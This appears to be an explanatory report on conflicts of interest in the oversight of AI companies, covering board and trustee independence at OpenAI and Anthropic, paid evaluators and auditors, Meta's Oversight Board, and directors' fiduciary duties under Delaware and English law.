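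Altman's investments affect his vote and his influence as chief executive, but not the count of independent directors. He has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation into his business dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine them before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Neither action is a finding of wrongdoing.

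The research measures can count a director as tied to management even if he openly doubts the company's conduct, as Paul Christiano does. He sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, which helps the Foundation meet the Delaware Department of Justice's condition that at least two of its directors serve only there. He left OpenAI in 2021, so the stock exchanges' three-year limit would not exclude him, while Fracassi and Tate would count his years there under Altman as a tie. Yet he has openly doubted that OpenAI is doing enough about catastrophic risk, and those same years gave him some of the knowledge he needs to disagree with its managers.

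### Anthropic's disinterested trustees

Anthropic requires the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be financially disinterested, which is a much stricter rule about stock than any exchange sets for directors. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, while a director can own a large amount of Anthropic stock and still pass Nasdaq's independence test.

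However, friendship and admiration are not financial interests. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so its managers have some chance to suggest people they like. A ban on owning stock also doesn't prevent a donor from helping a trustee's employer, which was one of the problems in *Oracle*. Neil Buddy Shah runs one nonprofit, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs another, the Center for a New American Security, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

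The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth makes this a practical concern. At the offering price, 80 percent of their Anthropic stock was worth about $113 billion, and global health and national security are both plausible causes for them to fund. A large gift to either organization could do a great deal of good, but it could also make the organization's leader reluctant to oppose the donors, even if no one ever mentioned the trust. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing any gifts that it or its founders make to trustees' employers, and by asking those trustees to step aside when the trust makes decisions about the founders.

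The newest trustee, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined in October 2026. One of the five seats remained vacant after his appointment. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and has written about AI models that give different answers to the same question. He should know how to question a weak experiment. Because his career is in physics and astronomy, he has less reason to worry about future jobs in the AI industry than an AI researcher would have, though he may need more help to understand the industry's models.

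### An executive on the nominating committee

Because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, its president, Daniela Amodei, can sit on the nominating committee. She is the chief executive's sister and, Financial Express reported, also chairs the board. Anthropic declined to comment for a Reuters report on its governance that KSL carried.

The usual reason for the exemption is that a majority owner, such as a family, will probably notice if managers choose weak directors, because its own money is at risk. This reason does not fit Anthropic well, because the trust's members have no money at risk and do the job part-time. They may still watch the managers carefully out of commitment to the mission, but Nasdaq's exemption does not depend on whether they do.

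Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy found that companies that appointed overly optimistic analysts were more likely to have managers on their nominating committees. This correlation comes from companies with no equivalent of the trust. It is a reason to watch whom the committee accepts, but it isn't evidence that Amodei has chosen anyone for being easy to please. She may know better than most outsiders which candidates understand AI.

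The committee matters most for the seventh seat, which the trust cannot fill without the committee's consent. Anthropic could give Amodei's place on the committee to an independent director without taking votes from the founders or the trust. Nasdaq will not require this change while the trust elects most of the board, so shareholders who want an independent nominating committee will have to persuade Anthropic to create one.

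## Oversight bodies paid by the companies they oversee

Besides directors and trustees, outside groups check AI companies. Evaluators test models, auditors compare a company's conduct with its promises, and nonprofits comment on both. Many of these groups receive money or other help from the companies they judge.

With any outside overseer, it helps to ask separately who pays it, who selects it, who can end the arrangement, and who controls what it may see and publish. A learner driver pays for a driving test, for example, but cannot choose the examiner, dismiss the examiner, or decide what the examiner sees. The payment would be much more worrying if the learner could do those things too.

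### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit an audit of their emissions each year. The factories used to choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the state's regulator.

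The old system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

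The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of the plants, the researchers chose the auditors by lottery and paid them a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants complied, but the engineers found that only 41 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

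The new arrangement made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused most of the dishonesty. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They thought the changes depended on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. Without the lottery, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors future clients.

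An AI company's evaluators have a similar reason to please a client, but their work is harder to check. Gujarat had numerical limits for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, while experts still disagree about how to measure many of an AI model's dangers. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest reports might have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

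Like AI companies, the plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters harder that day. An AI company could likewise give evaluators a more cautious version of a model than the one it later releases.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference to test whether who pays affects the rating.

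The study compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. If a stronger economy made all bonds safer, both agencies' ratings should have risen, so a change in the gap between them had to come from something else. Moody's gave the higher ratings before the switch, but S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

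S&P might have changed its methods in 1974 for other reasons, but such a change should have affected other bonds too. It is harder to say which ratings were right, because the study compares the agencies with each other and not with how many bonds later failed. S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying.

A bias of a fifth of a rating category would not turn a terrible bond into an excellent one. A similarly small bias in an AI evaluation would matter mainly for models close to the line between safe and unsafe, which are also the models for which a company most needs a good report.

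Changing who pays can change who benefits from the bias without removing it. Investors who already own a bond want its rating to stay high, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters favor what their investor clients want. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better at noticing it.

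The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends letting rating agencies charge the borrowers they rate. It argues that this gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even in the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage securities with better ratings defaulted less often. That is fair evidence that the agencies ranked the securities in the right order, but an agency can do that and still rate all of them too highly. A safety evaluator that made the same mistake would approve models that should have failed.

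### What nonprofits do after a donation

Companies can also pay organizations that have no formal duty to judge them but whose opinions seem independent. American agencies must invite public comments before they adopt most new rules. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments submitted between 2003 and 2016 with grants from foundations linked to America's largest companies.

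In the year after receiving a grant from a company, a nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on. A 5 percent chance, for example, would rise to nearly 9 percent. A company and a nonprofit may care about the same subjects anyway, so the researchers compared each pair with itself at other times. Grants as small as $5,000 counted, according to Chicago Booth, the business school at the University of Chicago.

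The nonprofits' comments also resembled their donors' comments more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the donor's own comment.

The least flattering explanation is that some nonprofits sell their opinions. Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million, with no conditions, to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began calling the evidence unclear.

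Alternatively, a company might find nonprofits that already agree with it and fund them so that they can speak. Bertrand and colleagues could not rule this out, though donors would need to time their grants very precisely to produce the pattern. Such funding would still mislead an agency that did not know about it, because the agency would hear more from the company's allies and assume they were neutral.

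*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that about 6 percent of corporate charity may be politically motivated, so most of it probably has other motives. But people who became rich from AI companies are likely to give away very large sums, including to groups that study AI. These groups should at least publish who funds them, so that lawmakers can take that funding into account.

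The study cannot show how a nonprofit behaves when its task is to judge the donor itself. The nonprofit might be more careful, because people would be watching for favoritism, or less careful, because the donor would have more to lose.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried harder than most technology companies to pay for an overseer without controlling it. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The board's members include academics, journalists and civil society leaders.

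Meta pays the Oversight Board's members through a trust, which also approves the budget and formally appoints and removes members. The company cannot take the money back, and the trust can spend it only on the board, as the Oversight Board explained when Meta made its second large payment. Under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), members' pay does not depend on what they decide. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for an unwelcome ruling, according to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019).

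Facebook had more influence over its Oversight Board at the beginning. It chose a small group of first members, who helped to choose the others, and the board has since taken the lead in selecting new ones. This followed the plan in Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). Facebook also ran the search for the first trustees. Anthropic's board similarly chose the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust and left them to elect their successors.

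| Year | What Meta promised or paid |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million |
| 2022 | $150 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
| 2026 | $13 million more, to keep the board running through 2028 |

These sums total at least $383 million if Meta keeps all its promises. But the latest pledge is less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 pledge, which CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* also described. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* had reported that the company might stop paying after 2028. Its unnamed sources said that Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and planned further cuts, and that staff expected layoffs.

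The trust therefore protects the money the board already has, but not its next grant. If Meta renews its support every few years, the board has more to fear as each payment runs out. Meta can let the board shrink without dismissing anyone or breaking the trust's terms.

Meta also has some control over the board's work. The board can order the company to remove or restore particular posts, but its policy advice is not binding, though Meta must respond to it within 60 days. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began to dismantle the company's American fact-checking program and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration. In April, the board criticized the company for acting "hastily" but could not reverse the changes. Platformer reported that Meta had also recently sent the board fewer cases and policy questions.

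By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported that Meta had carried out about 75 percent of the recommendations issued since 2020. That is a respectable record, but the percentage counts a small change to a notice as much as a major change of policy. Board members could also raise the percentage by recommending things Meta was already willing to do.

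The funding does not seem to have stopped the board from criticizing Meta. In October 2026, five months after the latest grant, the board's leaders publicly criticized Meta's handling of an Instagram account linked to the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. They also raised the election in Brazil. Meta blamed technical faults, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

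The Oversight Board seems more weak than captured. It criticizes the company that pays it but cannot stop the company's most important decisions. The funding cuts may be a response to the criticism, though Platformer's sources attribute them to budget pressure and changed priorities.

One option under discussion in April was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. Having several paying customers would make the board less dependent on Meta, but it would then need to win their business. Co-chair Paolo Carozza also wants to share the board's lessons with AI developers (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*).

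### The people who test AI models

METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but each company still decides whether METR can test its models, which version it gets and for how long.

The company may also control what an evaluator publishes. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it was published. A company has good reason to keep trade secrets and customer data out of such reports. But an evaluator who needs the communications department's approval may soften a criticism without being asked, and readers will not know what earlier drafts contained.

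| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | Who can end it | Who controls access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's auditors before the experiment | The plant | The plant | The plant, by hiring someone else | The plant sets the date; the regulator receives the report |
| Gujarat's auditors in the experiment | A central fund | A lottery | The researchers and the regulator | The plant sets the date; engineers repeat some readings |
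| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | The board and the trust | Meta, by not renewing its grant | Meta supplies much of the information; the board publishes its own decisions |
| METR's voluntary evaluations | METR's donors | The AI company and METR, by agreement | Either of them | The AI company controls access and sometimes approves the report |

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can notice things that never reach a formal report, such as a test that engineers keep postponing. But so far, OpenAI's embedded evaluators appear to have less access than Altman promised.

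Working inside a company could also make evaluators less willing to criticize it, because they would eat lunch with the people whose work they judge and might hope to work there later. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suggest that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But in Gujarat, auditors with close ties to industry became much more honest when their readings were checked and the plants no longer chose them.

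An embedded evaluator also depends on particular employees for access and explanations. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, for example, METR lost its technical contact at the company, although the two organizations kept working together.

Laws in Illinois and California, along with the White House accord of September 2026, require or invite AI companies to use outside auditors or evaluators. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state penalize those who break their own. This gives them a reason to promise little. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework commits it to work with third parties on evaluations and on tests of its safeguards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the document OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI can therefore drop outside evaluation without breaking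 the promise that California can enforce. The older policy remains in effect, but a company can usually change a voluntary policy at will.

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House accord, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors could still find useful things, especially at a company that wants to know about its failures. But if each company hires its own auditor and can replace it after a bad report, the audits will have the same weakness as Gujarat's audit system had before the experiment.

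An AI auditor would also need a clear question to answer. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they would find it much harder to certify that a model is safe, because the company may have promised the wrong tests. People could easily mistake a finding that the company ran its tests for a finding that the model is safe.

### The OpenAI Foundation's shares

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI Group, so it does not have to ask the company for a grant every few years. Not For Private Gain valued this stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. It is probably worth more now, because a November funding round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion.

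This wealth could make the Foundation a stronger overseer, because the company cannot pressure it by threatening to withhold a few million dollars. The Foundation would also lose heavily if a disaster or scandal destroyed OpenAI. A shareholder that plans to fund medical research for decades has good reason to worry about risks that a manager with a yearly bonus might ignore.

But nearly all of this wealth depends on the success of the company the Foundation oversees. If the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee stopped a release and OpenAI's value fell by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times what it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. Even directors who wanted nothing for themselves might hesitate, because the Foundation could spend that money on vaccines.

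OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave the OpenAI Foundation a right to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation is therefore rewarded with extra shares for very fast growth, but not for a slower, safer path that multiplies the company's value by eight.

The Foundation also can't lose more than its $200 billion stake in a disaster, while the public's losses have no such limit. Suppose a new model would raise OpenAI's value by 2 percent but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage and bankrupting the company. The Foundation would gain about $4 billion from the release and expect to lose $2 billion, or 1 percent of its stake. It should approve the release as an investor but refuse it as an overseer, because the public's expected loss is $50 billion.

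Formally, the $4 billion should not affect safety decisions, because directors are allowed to consider only OpenAI's mission when making them. This rule may work well when directors know that a decision is about safety. It will help less if they have come to see a high share price as part of the mission.

There is some evidence that ownership can affect an overseer's judgement. After Moody's became a public company in 2000, two investors held about 23.5 percent of it for a decade. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two investors had important stakes more favorably than S&P did. The difference was bigger for larger and older investments. The Foundation's tie is more direct because the Foundation itself owns shares in the company it judges, whereas at Moody's the stakes belonged to its owners. On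 the other hand, Moody's had no charter requiring it to put a public mission first.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants could create further dependence. According to its website, one of its main programs supports technical work to reduce the risks of AI. Researchers who rely on that program will have a funder whose wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's share price. They may do excellent work and still hesitate to publish a finding that could hurt the company.

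Critics have also asked whether the Foundation sometimes pays for things that the company should buy. Not For Private Gain noted that the Foundation helped to launch RAISE US, a nonprofit that prepares workers for AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies. OpenAI has suggested that AI companies give the federal government 5 percent of their stock. If OpenAI's share came from the Foundation, the other investors would keep all their stock. OpenAI has not decided which shares it would use, so this is still a question for the Foundation's directors, and it is too early to criticize them for it.

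The Foundation could reduce the conflict most simply by selling some shares and investing the money elsewhere. It appoints OpenAI Group's directors through a special class of stock, so it should not need its whole financial stake to keep control. Selling half would cut the $10 billion loss in the earlier example to $5 billion. The sale would also give the Foundation cash for its grants, which are small for its size. The Foundation is not subject to the American rule that generally makes private foundations pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be $10 billion in its case.

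Large sales by the Foundation might alarm other investors and lower the share price, because the Foundation knows OpenAI better than any other owner does. The Foundation would also earn less if OpenAI kept growing, and its directors would have to explain why they gave up money that could have gone to charity to protect their own judgement. Selling gradually, on a schedule fixed in advance, would make each sale less alarming.

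### Ways to weaken a company's hold

**Pooled levies.** AI companies could pay a fixed share of their revenue into a fund that hires evaluators for all of them. At their third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in revenue of about $108 billion a year, so a 0.1 percent levy would raise about $108 million. No evaluator would lose money by criticizing one company. But Anthropic alone would supply more than 60 percent of the fund and could press lawmakers to cut the rate. Companies would also have a reason to influence whoever runs the fund. The Gujarat experiment did not test this danger, because its researchers raised the money themselves.

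**Random assignment.** Assigning evaluators by lottery stops a company from choosing a lenient one. If one of four qualified evaluators is lenient, a company that knows this can choose it every time, but a lottery would pick it only a quarter of the time. But few organizations can test the most advanced models, and some of them know much more about hacking than about biology. Excluding those with conflicts of interest might leave only one or two to choose from. A lottery would work better for routine checks that many firms could learn to do.

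**Fixed terms.** An evaluator with a guaranteed three-year contract can publish a bad report in the first year without losing the work. As the contract nears its end, the evaluator may be tempted to go easy on the company to win renewal. A ban on renewal would remove that temptation but would force out people who had just learned how the company works. Even a ban might not be enough. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant, but they still misreported because they needed other plants to hire them afterward.

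**Endowments.** A company can give an overseer enough money at the start for it to operate on the investment income. At a return of 4 percent after inflation, Meta would have needed to provide $750 million to give its Oversight Board $30 million a year forever. That is about twice what it has promised so far, but less than 1 percent of what Anthropic received from its stock offering. The endowment should not consist of the company's own shares, or the overseer will have the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation. An overseer that never needs new money may also become lazy or eccentric, and the company could not correct it by withholding funds. Someone else, such as a court or a regulator, would need the power to replace its members.

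All four remedies would benefit from repeat checks like those in Gujarat. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, which is easier than remeasuring a factory's smoke ten days later. The second team would catch invented or careless results but could still miss a danger that neither team had thought to test for.

None of these arrangements gives an evaluator access to a company that refuses to cooperate. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Under a voluntary agreement, an AI company that turns away an evaluator risks little more than bad publicity.

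## Directors' duties: what they are and to whom they are owed

An AI company can refuse to work with an outside evaluator but not with its own directors, who also have legal duties that evaluators do not. A director who approves a dangerous model to please an investor may well be breaching one of those duties. Whether that matters in practice depends on the company's legal form, which determines to whom the directors owe their duties and who can sue them.

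### Care, loyalty and the courts' deference

The duty of care mainly requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent for agreeing to sell it after a two-hour meeting without reading the terms. Delaware's legislature then let companies adopt a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies now have one. At an AI company with such a provision, directors who approved a model after twenty minutes without opening the safety report could breach their duty of care and owe no damages.

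The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own and to act in good faith, and no charter can excuse them from it. Good faith includes making some effort to watch for trouble. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case over Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream, the court let the lawsuit go ahead because the board seemed to have no system for learning about food safety, the greatest danger to a company that made only ice cream. An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if they had no way to hear about dangerous models. But a mediocre system would probably protect them, because judges look for an honest effort and don't require it to succeed.

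Judges rarely second-guess a board's decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will uphold a decision with any rational purpose if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. A disinterested board will therefore probably win in court whether it delays a model for six months or rushes its release. If most directors had a conflict of interest, however, they must usually prove that the decision was entirely fair, in both the process they followed and the price.

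### Whom directors serve in each form

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximize the company's value for its residual claimants, the people who receive whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. These are normally the common stockholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the court applied this duty strictly to Craigslist, a classified-advertising site that offered most of its services for free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, together controlled the company and had adopted a takeover defense to protect that culture from future owners. The court struck the defense down because directors of a for-profit company could not openly put public service ahead of the stockholders. Even a stockholder with a single share can sue directors on the company's behalf.

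Directors of a public benefit corporation avoid the problem Newmark and Buckmaster faced, because they must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the people it affects. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* does not set how much weight each of these gets, so two boards could read the same safety report, make opposite decisions and both comply. The statute protects a director whose decision was "both informed and disinterested", unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it.

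The directors of a PBC owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they have to consider. Someone harmed by an AI model might sue the company for the injury, but could not sue its directors for giving outsiders' interests too little weight. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can bring that case. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2 percent. OpenAI Group is not listed, so stockholders would need shares worth about $25 billion at the November 2026 valuation. At Anthropic, about 24,000 shares at the offering price would be enough.

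Large funders easily meet the stock ownership requirement for suing directors. Amazon, for example, cannot vote for Anthropic's directors, but it owns enough stock to sue them for neglecting its financial interests. A charity with $2 million of Anthropic stock could also sue, on the grounds that the directors had neglected other people's interests. Either suit would probably fail if the directors were informed and disinterested.

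The Delaware Code also provides that when directors balance the three interests, owning shares in the PBC does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A founder with $20 billion of Anthropic stock could therefore count as disinterested in a decision to delay a model. If directors without a conflict fail to balance the interests, the law does not treat the failure as disloyalty unless the company's charter does.

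A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the organization and its charitable purpose. The beneficiaries are often too numerous to identify, so the state's attorney general usually acts for them. Delaware's attorney general, who is elected by a state of about a million people, represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit. She identified them as "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

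| Form | What directors must pursue | Who can sue them | What a director risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | Value for the stockholders | Any stockholder, on the company's behalf | Damages for disloyalty, but usually not for carelessness |
| Public benefit corporation | A balance of three interests | For a failure to balance, holders of 2% of the shares, or $2 million of listed stock if that is less | Little, if the decision was informed and disinterested |
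| Nonprofit | Its charitable purpose | The attorney general, and sometimes fellow directors | Removal, or a court order to repay money or undo a deal |

### Directors with two sets of duties

In Delaware, a director appointed by a venture firm owes the company and its stockholders the same duties as every other director. The appointment creates no separate duty to the firm within the company, although people often talk as if the director worked for the firm.

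A director's other job can create a conflict. Suppose a fund that owns part of an AI company appoints a retired judge to its board. If she has no other connection with the fund, she has only her duties as a director of the company. If the fund appoints one of its own partners, he also owes duties to the people whose money the fund manages. He is then a dual fiduciary, and his two sets of duties conflict whenever the fund would gain from something that hurts the company.

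In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal owned 50.5 percent of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both companies' boards used UOP's information to study the purchase for Signal and concluded that it would be a good investment at any price up to $24 a share. Signal offered $21, and the two men did not show their study to UOP's other directors. Paying $24 would have reduced Signal's expected return only from 15.7 percent to 15.5 percent, but given UOP's other shareholders about $17 million more.

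Delaware's Supreme Court held that someone who sits on two boards owes each company full loyalty. The two men who sat on the boards of both Signal and UOP could have stayed out of the matter completely, or UOP could have let its independent directors negotiate. Neither happened, so Signal and its directors had to show that the deal was fair, and they could not.

A dual fiduciary, who owes duties to two organizations, has no conflict when both want the same thing. An investment fund and an AI company might both want to delay a model that could ruin them. But if the fund must return cash to its own investors next year, the fund's partner on the company's board may be the only director for whom a six-month delay is a serious problem.

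### How the Trados directors won

Trados made translation software and took money from several venture capital firms starting in 2000. The firms received preferred stock and board seats. In 2005, the directors sold the company for $60 million. The preferred stockholders had a right to the first $57.9 million, which would have left $2.1 million for the common stockholders.

The board had also promised the managers a bonus for completing a sale, which took the first $7.8 million of the proceeds. The preferred stockholders got the remaining $52.2 million, about a tenth less than the charter promised them, and the common stockholders received nothing. A common stockholder sued, arguing that the directors should have kept the company going.

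A simplified example shows why preferred and common stockholders might disagree. Suppose preferred stockholders receive the first $58 million from any sale and common stockholders receive the rest. The company can sell now for $60 million, or continue with an even chance of being worth $110 million or $20 million.

| Choice | Preferred stockholders | Common stockholders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
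| Sell now | $58 million | $2 million | $60 million |
| Continue (average result) | $39 million | $26 million | $65 million |

The company is worth more on average if it continues, but the investors do much better if it sells. A partner in one of their funds cannot fully satisfy both groups.

Six of the seven Trados directors had a conflict of interest in the company's sale. Three were partners in venture firms that held preferred stock, one had close ties to such a firm, and two were managers who received bonuses. The seventh, Klaus-Dieter Laidig, also owed his seat to an investor, but he was a technology consultant who did only a little paid work for that investor. The court therefore objected to the directors' other duties and interests, not simply to who had appointed them.

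The evidence also showed how investors' priorities can differ from a company's. Sameer Gandhi, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, told colleagues in 2003 that Trados was making progress but that Sequoia did not own enough of it to earn a meaningful return. In early 2004, after a year of record revenue, he asked an investment banker to start discussing a sale with the chief executive. The company did have problems. It lost $2.5 million in the next quarter and had only $6.6 million in cash left.

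Because most of the board had a conflict of interest, the directors had to prove that the sale of the company was entirely fair. Vice Chancellor Laster (2013), in *In re Trados Inc. S'holders Litig*, found that they had not followed a fair process and that some of their testimony was hard to believe. He still ruled in their favor because he concluded that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so its owners were no worse off when they received nothing.

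*Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* (Berger, 2013), written by the directors' lawyer, describes the facts as a common pattern in sales of venture-backed companies. Directors in such sales are still at risk despite the decision. The Trados directors spent years in litigation and would probably have lost if the stock had been worth even a modest amount. Since 2025, Delaware has let a conflicted board protect a deal like this by having at least two disinterested directors approve it, but Trados seems to have had only one.

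*Trados* would be hard to apply to a safety decision. The judge in that case could compare a share's estimated value with what its owner received. If conflicted directors released a dangerous AI model, a court could ask whether the stockholders had lost money, but the people most at risk would usually own no stock.

### Nominee directors in English law

English lawyers call someone a nominee director if a particular shareholder chose them for the board. The Companies Act 2006 gives nominees the same duties as other directors, who must promote the success of the company, exercise independent judgement and avoid conflicts of interest. Nominees may consider what their shareholder wants, but only as far as they honestly believe it is compatible with the company's interests.

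*Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v. Meyer* (1959) involved a shareholder that was also a supplier. The society had formed a company with two experienced businessmen to make rayon cloth, kept a majority of the shares and nominated three of the five directors. When it no longer needed the two men, it cut off the company's supply of materials, and its nominees did nothing. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ordered the society to buy the two men's shares at a fair price. If a cloud provider nominated a director of an English AI company and then cut off the company's access to chips, the director could not justify staying silent by pointing to the provider's wishes.

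A shareholder is not automatically liable when a director it nominated does the job badly. In *Kuwait Asia Bank v. National Mutual Life Nominees* (1990), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that a bank was not liable for the carelessness of two employees it had placed on another company's board. As directors, they had to ignore the bank's wishes, so the bank was not responsible for their work. An investor can therefore benefit from a compliant nominee at little legal risk, as long as it does not tell the nominee what to do.

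English and Delaware law differ more over what information a director may share with an investor. An English nominee director generally needs the company's permission to pass confidential papers to the shareholder who nominated them. Delaware's courts have usually let a fund see what its partner receives as a director, if everyone understood that the partner represented the fund. In Delaware, a fund with a board seat may therefore learn about a delayed model as early as a fund with a board observer.

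### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

At OpenAI, one group of directors serves both a charity and a company with stockholders. The arrangement began on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI completed its restructuring. According to The Fletcher School, investors had pressed for a change, and their late-2024 funding would have become debt without it.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and with OpenAI's first proposal.

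| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit's power over the business | Management of the business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

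Before the restructuring, Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a PBC's directors would not ordinarily have a duty to put the mission first unless its charter imposed one. OpenAI itself had described the planned company as one that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission" (OpenAI (2025), *Evolving OpenAI's structure*). The attorneys general responded by requiring a clause in OpenAI Group's charter that makes directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On other issues, such as lobbying, directors can still weigh the mission against profit.

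Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's special shares give it the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and the power to remove them. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create other stock with a vote on directors. Investors therefore cannot weaken the Foundation's right to choose the board without its agreement.

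However, investors can help remove directors. *Not For Private Gain* found that a two-thirds vote of the Group's shareholders can dismiss a director, although other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board (three directors on a board of nine) in any twelve months.

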